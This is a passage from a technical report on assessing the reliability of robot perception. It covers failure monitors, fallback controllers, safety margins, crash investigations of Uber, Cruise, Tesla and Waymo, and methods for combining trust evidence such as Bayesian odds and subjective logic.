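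The three measures are shares of all pictures. Safety gain is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted pictures |
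|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all pictures and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The pictures that all three monitors accepted had an error rate of 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for the full set. The best single monitor was OMS, which rejected 11% of the pictures and caught 20% of the errors.

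This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which engineers have evidence. Rejecting a picture from outside those conditions is reasonable even if the detector is right.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the test pictures in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not notice. This table shows four of the 15 tests, with the monitors' figures recalculated as shares of the wrong and right answers:

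| Test | Detector wrong | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct answers rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The OOD monitor often recognized degraded pictures, but in these four tests it could not identify which ones the detector would get wrong. In medium fog, it rejected most pictures even though the detector was right on 74% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare. They may be rare for an airline, but a patrol robot in a foggy town would have to stay parked on many nights. Dario and colleagues also concede that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

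### Most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor raises many false alarms if the model rarely fails. Suppose the patrol robot has 10,000 encounters and its detector misses 200 people. A monitor catches 90% of the misses and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers:

| | Detector missed the person | Detector found the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
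| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are real, and the monitor lets 20 misses through. In general, if m is the model's miss rate, c the share of misses caught and f the false-alarm rate:

share of real alarms = m·c / (m·c + (1 − m)·f)

In fog, where the detector misses 19% of people, 81% of the alarms from the same monitor would be real. In clear weather, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the alarms to be real. A supplier who tests a monitor mostly on difficult pictures can therefore make its alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be on an ordinary night.

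The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor scores encounters or frames. At 20 encounters per shift, 490 false alarms over 500 shifts is about one a night, which a guard could tolerate. If the monitor instead flagged 5% of correct frames, it would raise about 18,000 false alarms in a ten-hour shift, or one every two seconds. The designer could require several doubtful frames in a row before raising an alarm, but the robot would then have less time to brake.

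### Predicting when a detector misses people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in a picture. The monitor compares the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into two lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between them. A small angle suggests that the detector's representation of the scene agrees with DINO's, and a large angle triggers an alarm.

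The experiment used COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, with the alarm threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation pictures. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the pictures that each monitor accepted. The last two columns cover COCO-O, a collection of unfamiliar pictures with six themes, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar themes |
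|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| DINO features alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Detector and DINO compared | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

This is a large improvement for ordinary photographs, where the distance score was almost useless. The score's poor performance there supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that errors on familiar pictures need not look unusual. But part of the advantage comes from training on examples of the detector's failures, which the distance score did not use.

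The improvement on novel pictures is much smaller. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that recall is 85% on both ordinary and novel pictures, but their results show 34.2% for the novel ones. The weather result is more relevant to a patrol robot, which doesn't have to recognize sketches and tattoos. Even in that test, the detector missed more than a quarter of the people in pictures the monitor had accepted. The monitor also runs a second large network on each picture, and the researchers leave the resulting delay for future work.

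### Detecting failures of robot policies

A monitor can follow a policy through a whole attempt, so it can use more information than a confidence score calculated before the robot moves. *SAFE* (2025) feeds a VLA's internal features into a small network that outputs a failure score at each step. It trains the network on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then tests it on new tasks.

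The table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones on unseen tasks in simulation. The first three columns use LIBERO-10 and the last uses another simulator, SimplerEnv.

| Failure score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simplest version | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Distance to earlier successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
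| Variation in gripper commands | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |

The *SAFE* network had the best average, 0.78, but not the best result for every policy. Comparing successive plans worked well for π0-FAST but was no better than guessing for π0 in LIBERO-10. The *SAFE* network added less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten plans made π0-FAST more than twice as slow.

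When a test pools several tasks, a monitor can score well just by learning which tasks are hard, a weakness Keller and colleagues found in confidence scores. Each SimplerEnv test used only one unseen task, so the 0.85 there is better evidence that the network can distinguish failing attempts from successful ones.

*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using successful attempts. This limits the share of new successes that trigger a false alarm, provided they are exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new task. It does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

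FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful attempts and flags departures from them, so developers don't have to collect examples of every kind of failure. In simulation, its best balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. If both shares were 76% and a policy failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch 38 failures and wrongly flag 228 successes, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

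Warning time matters as much as accuracy. The *SAFE* experiments measured how far into a failed attempt the first alarm came, and some alarms may have come before the point where a person judged the attempt to have failed. But in two examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. After a slip, the robot can still try again with a toy, but a glass may already have broken. FAIL-Detect's average best detection time was shorter than a successful attempt. That is a weak standard, because an alarm at 15 seconds would meet it even if the robot had dropped the glass three seconds into a 20-second task.

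### Handing control to something simpler

When a monitor raises an alarm, a simpler controller can take over. In a Simplex design, a complex controller normally drives the robot, and a switch transfers control to a simple, thoroughly checked controller before the robot reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. In a doer/checker design, the learned policy proposes each action and a separate checker blocks unsafe ones. For example, a policy could plan the patrol robot's path while a short program rejected any path too close to an object the laser scanner had measured. Engineers can verify that program much more easily than the policy, because checking a path is simpler than planning one.

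Both designs depend on the alarm coming in time. At 1.4 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about half a metre to stop. Each tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 14 centimetres. Yun and Azizan point out that fallback controllers can fail if the reaction comes too late or the robot can't avoid the unfamiliar situation.

The fallback also needs trustworthy information. If the checker relies on a camera detector that has missed a person, it will approve a path through that person.

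### Widening the safety margin

Yun and Azizan's method, ATOM-CBF, lets the robot continue but makes it keep a larger distance when its perception model is uncertain. It builds on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe. A filter changes the controller's commands as little as possible, while limiting how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. Because the robot only has an estimate of its position relative to the obstacle, the filter allows for an error in the estimate:

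error margin = φ × uncertainty

The margin is the uncertainty multiplied by φ, the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty in a set of calibration examples. If φ is 0.5 metres, an uncertainty of 0.2 gives a margin of 0.1 metres, and an uncertainty of 2 in fog gives a margin of 1 metre. The method doesn't need correct answers during operation, but it assumes that the uncertainty rises enough whenever the error does.

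In simulation, a small racing car with lidar had learned to locate small round obstacles and then met much larger squares, triangles and stars. Yun and Azizan ran 1,000 trials with each filter:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF, uncertainty from one network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF, uncertainty from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

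The ensemble was better at recognizing unfamiliar obstacles, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but the car performed worse with it. The ensemble's uncertainty rose so sharply that the car usually did not pass.

The single-network version avoided every collision even though its margin covered the true error in distance only 21% of the time. A reliable bound on the error therefore can't explain its success in these trials, and the car might collide if the obstacle or route were different. Its success also depends on discarding calibration examples with unusual uncertainty. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all of them, φ grew and the car reached the goal in only 28.3% of trials.

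In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera was trained on spheres in clear scenes, then approached a cube in fog. It collided in 97 of 100 trials without the margin and in none of 100 with it, though the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate with the margin is still about 3%. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test could not show whether the margin made it too cautious to be useful. Both experiments used a single stationary obstacle of known size.

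### Correcting the perception output

A robot can also replace the perception model's estimate with a more cautious one instead of enlarging a margin. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that had to keep to its lane and stay behind another vehicle. They collected 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values from three hours of simulated driving, and trained a second network to turn each estimate into a set of possible true states. During operation, the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. For example, if the estimated gap is 20 metres but the true gap could be from 14 to 23 metres, the car drives as though the gap were 14 metres.

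Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under three main assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The third assumption is reasonable for braking but less so for steering. If the set includes positions on both sides of the lane's centre, a steering correction meant for one side could push the car further off course if it is actually on the other.

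The tests covered 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the learned perception models, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average.

In the 12 remaining failures, the set did not always contain the true state, so the proof did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the controller. In bad weather, the correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third, so an owner could not judge the car's safety from a score for the correction alone.

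### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a robot should stop when an alarm sounds depends on the robot and its surroundings. Stopping is often the right response for a robot moving at walking pace, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft on its final approach can't stop. A drone still has to land somewhere, and a robot arm that freezes may keep someone's hand trapped. Even the patrol robot could stop on a blind ramp or in the path of an ambulance.

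The base-rate example shows when a monitor would do more harm than good. In the earlier car-park example, one missed encounter in 20 ended in a collision, so 200 misses would cause about ten collisions. If all its alarms came in time, the monitor would prevent nine of them but stop the robot 670 times. The robot would be safer without the monitor if more than about 1.3% of those stops caused an equally serious accident. That rate is unlikely in a quiet car park but quite possible on a fast road.

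A designer therefore has to choose a response for each situation, such as slowing down, leaving the lane before stopping, or relying on another sensor until the robot reaches a safe place. These responses also need testing, because the robot will carry them out when its perception is worst.

### Scoring the monitor itself

A monitor can fail, and many monitors are learned components themselves, so a trust score for the detector does not cover them. In the base-rate example, the monitor gives the wrong verdict on 510 of 10,000 encounters, or 5.1%. It is tempting to multiply this by the detector's 2% miss rate and conclude that both fail together in 0.1% of encounters. The true figure is 0.2%, because what matters is how often the monitor stays silent when the detector has missed someone:

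P(undetected miss) = P(miss) × P(no alarm, given a miss)

The last term depends on why the detector fails. Suppose half of the 200 misses happen in fog, where the monitor catches 95%, and half involve dark coats on dark tarmac, where it catches 20%. It would then catch 115 misses and let 85 through, over four times as many as in the original example. A supplier who had tested the monitor only in fog would not know about the 20% catch rate.

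A monitor that reads the detector's internal values is especially likely to fail on the same inputs as the detector, since whatever distorts the picture also distorts those values. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, the OMS monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors on the original pictures but only 6% under strong noise, when the detector was wrong 82% of the time. It was also more likely to reject a correct answer than a wrong one. The OOD monitor, which measured the pictures directly, rejected everything, so the aircraft would at least not have used the wrong answers. A monitor with its own sensor would be even more independent, although fog can affect both a camera and a laser scanner.

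An owner should ask for the monitor's catch rate, false-alarm rate and warning time, separately for each kind of failure. These take a long time to measure because the catch rate can only be measured on real misses by the detector. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of misses, a tester needs to see it catch 29 in a row. With a 2% miss rate and 20 encounters per shift, collecting 29 misses would take about 73 shifts. The tester also has to check the monitor again whenever the developers retrain the detector.

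## What accidents and fleet records show

A detector, its monitor and the fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Accident investigators can reconstruct such a failure step by step for one crash, and fleet records show how often whole vehicles crash. For the Uber, Cruise and Tesla crashes, this section suggests which score would have given warning before deployment. These suggestions are inferences from the facts the investigators reported, because the investigators did not ask that question.

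### Uber and the changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and this timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

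| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
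| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. For example, it normally predicted that a "vehicle" in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

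The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they had programmed a one-second delay before braking to let the car check the hazard or the operator take over. By then the car could not avoid the woman within its braking limits, and the engineers had not designed it to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down, towards where she kept her phone, for five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

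NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

The sensors had detected something early enough for the car to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking at up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 42 metres, and the car was that far from the point of impact 2.2 seconds before the crash. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash would have left just enough time to stop.

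An ordinary detection score would have counted much of this encounter as a success, because the system tracked an object throughout. A certified radius would not have helped, because it covers small changes to one input, not a sequence of labels. Trials with people crossing away from crosswalks would probably have exposed the fault if the testers had scored whether the software predicted each person's path in time. A monitor for changing labels might also have worked, since the third change came about 3.8 seconds before impact, which left 1.6 seconds to spare. But nobody knows how many false alarms such a monitor would have raised, and false alarms were the reason for the one-second delay.

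Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. We can't calculate a failure rate for people crossing in front of a car away from a crosswalk from the number of trips, because it doesn't show how often such crossings had happened.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have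 started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the new version would respond to other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew how the old version had failed in this crash.

### Cruise and the harmful pullover

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph as it pulled over, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

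Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before hitting her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

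Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind that decision. The software did not detect where the woman was, it misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and it was wrong about the car's position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have had little purpose even after a side impact. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view until the car stopped, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

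A good score for pedestrian detection would not have revealed the problem, because the detector worked well until the collision. A collision-classification score averaged over a test set might not have helped much either, since very few collisions in any test set leave a person under the car. An out-of-distribution monitor might have flagged the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs, but an alarm would have been useless or even harmful if the car was programmed to respond by pulling over.

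The most useful test would have been to check the fallback by simulating a person under the car, giving the software the wrong collision type and seeing whether the car moved. Engineers could also have added a simple rule for conflicting evidence. If the car has been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead and loses her at the moment of a collision, it should stay where it is until someone has checked.

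Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from a report that Cruise commissioned. The report has two parts (Koopman, 2024): a 109-page investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of it about who knew what and when, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by Exponent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. As Cruise acknowledged in its own statement, the department said that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A fleet record compiled from such disclosures would have included the impact but not the dragging.

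### Tesla and the late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car while a driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. When it closed the first stage in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system that monitors FSD's cameras failed to detect common conditions that impaired them, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed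 more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has given no reason to think the other six would have gone differently.

NHTSA (2026) then opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. News searches found no published reply, recall or closure of the investigation since then. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way.

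This is the clearest case for scoring the monitor separately from the model it watches. NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures that a buyer would want:

- how often the monitor was right and wrong, with and without an alarm
- the threshold at which it raised an alarm, and any changes to that threshold
- the time between the start of poor visibility, its detection and the warning
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
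- the conditions that it can't recognize at all

NHTSA also asked about changes that Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they had led to more misses. Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off between needless braking and misses when they added their one-second delay.

A correct alarm helps only if the driver notices it. A 2024 update changed the colour of one of Tesla's degradation warnings from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know what testing supported this. Measuring only how often the monitor catches problems would not show the effect of such a change, so testers also need to measure how often drivers respond in time.

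NHTSA could not calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes because it still lacked figures for how far the cars had driven under FSD. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found its largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

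Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, on its own website. The first three rows below use those figures. The last row comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which Waymo lists among its research partners. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact.

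| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The human benchmark is also uncertain and depends on several choices. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and the miles that passenger vehicles drove in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. For injury crashes, they also assume that human drivers don't report 32% to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The benchmark would have to be more than five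 times too high for the difference to disappear, which seems very unlikely.

Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that a private driver would ignore. IIHS researchers therefore removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each remaining crash. Across all the companies that reported, 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, though other researchers might have judged some of them differently.

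Safety comparisons based on insurance claims do not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to newer cars with modern driver assistance.

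These studies measure different things and cover some of the same miles, but together they are strong evidence that Waymo's service crashes less often than human drivers do on similar streets. IIHS found that the difference varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a 4% higher crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Faults that an average can hide

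Waymo's average also combines crash types with very different results. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure may partly reflect how other people drive.

A repeated fault could easily go unnoticed in such figures. If one kind of scene had caused three additional serious crashes, Waymo's total would have doubled to six, and the reduction would still have been 90%. Someone has to read the individual reports to find out whether the same kind of scene recurs.

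Regulators can find a pattern in crashes even without a crash rate. They began investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles about five years ago, and a later recall covered about 2.03 million cars. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, tests at simulated emergency scenes would be more relevant than another million miles of ordinary driving.

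Some decision faults may never appear in crash data. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in these zones. The file lists four incidents and no crashes. The allegation is unproven, but an operator could test it in an afternoon by comparing the cars' speeds with the posted limits, without waiting for a crash.

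### From a fleet record to a component's score

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles measures the whole service, so nobody can work out the detector's miss rate from it. A better detector might lower the crash rate, but so might a lower speed or an easier route.

The software also changes over the period in which the miles are driven. Waymo drove roughly a third of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, and nearly four-fifths of the total falls outside the peer-reviewed study. Figures pooled over several years would change only slowly if a new version were worse. To assess the current version, an owner needs separate figures for it, which will have much wider intervals because they cover fewer miles.

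Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but a company's mix can look normal when its crash rate is high. Redactions also make individual cases hard to study. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the question of how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

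All of these records concern cars on public roads. Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, drones and humanoid robots differ from cars in speed, surroundings and the ways they can injure someone, so a car's crash rate can't be used as theirs. The patrol robot's owner would have to build a record from the robot's own work, logging every encounter, near miss and needless stop as well as accidents. Accident records alone aren't enough because a robot at walking pace may go years without a serious collision even if its detector regularly misses people who then step aside.

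## Combining the evidence and deciding what the robot may do

The patrol robot's owner may by now have a certified radius for the detector, its results in simulated fog, a counted miss rate, a calibration error, a catch rate for the monitor and a log of near misses. None of these is enough on its own to decide whether the robot may drive tonight, or how fast. The owner can merge them into one score or use them as evidence in an argument for a specific use of the robot.

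### Multiplying, averaging and taking the lowest

Suppose a robot's five layers (the whole system, hardware, software, supply chain and AI) each score 0.9. The total depends on the rule:

| Rule | All five layers at 0.9 | Four at 1, one at 0.5 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | A strong layer makes up for a weak one |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.50 | Layers fail only on occasions when the weakest also fails |
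| Product | 0.59 | 0.50 | Layers fail independently |
| 1 minus all the shortfalls | 0.50 | 0.50 | No two layers fail on the same occasion |

The last three rows also rely on the assumptions that each score is the probability that a layer works and that the robot needs all five layers. If we don't know how often the layers fail together, the probability that all five work could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The product is too optimistic if the layers tend to fail on different occasions, even though it looks cautious.

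The right rule also depends on how the parts work together. If any one of five parts could prevent a collision on its own, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.99999.

Another drawback of multiplication is that the total falls as the list of layers grows. Ten layers at 0.9 give 0.35. An engineer who splits "software" into "operating system" and "applications", and gives each 0.9, lowers the robot's score even though the robot is the same.

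Many trust scores aren't probabilities. In ICAMARS, a supplier's 0.9 comes from a scorecard and a detector's 0.9 is calculated from a distance, so their product, 0.81, isn't a probability either. Taking the lowest score makes more sense for such scores, but only if their scales are comparable, so someone has to decide whether 0.7 for software is worse than 0.8 for a supplier.

### Counting the same evidence twice

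A Bayesian calculation can combine different kinds of test result, because it asks only how strongly each one favours a conclusion. Suppose an owner thinks a detector is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so the odds are 1 to 1. A reliable detector would pass a certain test 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. A pass therefore favours "reliable" by 4 to 1, and a pass in a second, independent test of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 1:

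probability of "reliable" = 16 / (16 + 1) = 94%

If the second test repeats the first, perhaps because the supplier ran the same program on the same images, its result was certain in advance and adds no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the second test repeats the first test's result half the time and is otherwise independent. After one pass, a reliable detector would pass again 90% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. The second pass favours "reliable" by only 1.5 to 1, which brings the probability that the detector is reliable to 86%. In general, the owner has to estimate how much more likely each new result is for a reliable detector than for an unreliable one, given the results already counted.

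Scores for robustness, confidence and monitoring often overlap in this way. Suppose a supplier uses the same 1,000 recorded encounters to test the detector in simulated fog, measure its calibration, and check the monitor. All three results are good, and each on its own would favour "reliable" by 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. But if the recordings include nobody in a dark coat at night, none of the tests could have revealed that the detector misses such people. Similarly, if the labeller overlooked someone in a recording, the detector's "nobody there" counts as correct in all three tests.

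The three scores aren't completely redundant, since a detector can withstand fog and still be overconfident. The right figure is therefore probably between 80% and 98%, and the supplier can't estimate it more precisely without fresh recordings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. It also recommends grouping computer-generated test cases by cause, so that a thousand variants of one problem aren't mistaken for broad coverage.

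### Opinions that include uncertainty

A probability of 0.8 can come from thousands of trials or from hardly any. Subjective logic, an extension of probability theory, keeps these cases apart by describing an opinion with three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability that someone would assign without any evidence. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, calculate an opinion from r results in favour of a statement and s against it:

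b = r / (r + s + 2)  
d = s / (r + s + 2)  
u = 2 / (r + s + 2)  
probability = b + a · u

Suppose the patrol robot has met eight people in fog and its detector found seven. The opinion that it will find the next one has b = 0.7, d = 0.1 and u = 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.8. A detector that found 799 of 998 people also gets 0.8, but its opinion has b = 0.799, d = 0.199 and u = 0.002. The first detector needs more testing, because it could turn out to be much better or much worse. The second detector misses about one person in five, and more testing won't help.

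*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out a rule for second-hand opinions. The owner multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the owner's belief in the source, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. If the seven-out-of-eight result comes from a supplier and the owner's belief in that supplier is 0.8, the opinion becomes b = 0.56, d = 0.08 and u = 0.36. Doubts about the supplier make the owner less certain about the detector but don't count as evidence against it.

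Merging two opinions takes more care, because subjective logic has one rule for separate evidence and another for shared evidence, and someone has to know which applies. If two testers watched separate sets of eight encounters and each saw the detector find the person in seven, the owner can add their evidence to get 14 out of 16, and the uncertainty falls to 0.11. If both testers watched the same eight encounters, the owner should average the opinions, which leaves the uncertainty at 0.2.

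Ouattara and colleagues use this logic inside neural networks. Their system, PaTAS, runs alongside a network and has a "trust node" for each neuron. The node discounts the opinion on each input by the opinion on the weight that multiplies it, then averages the results. The opinions on the weights come from training, where small corrections to a weight raise belief in it, large corrections count against it, and distrusted labels lower the belief further.

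The resulting trust values do not measure accuracy. In one test on handwritten digits, a small network trained on trusted data reached 95% accuracy and a trust value of 0.78. A larger network trained on noisy data that the researchers had rated as fully uncertain reached 93% accuracy and a trust value of 0.34. The values also depend on the threshold the researchers set between a small correction and a large one. For a network that classified breast tumours, changing this threshold lowered the trust value from 0.88 to 0.62, although accuracy stayed the same.

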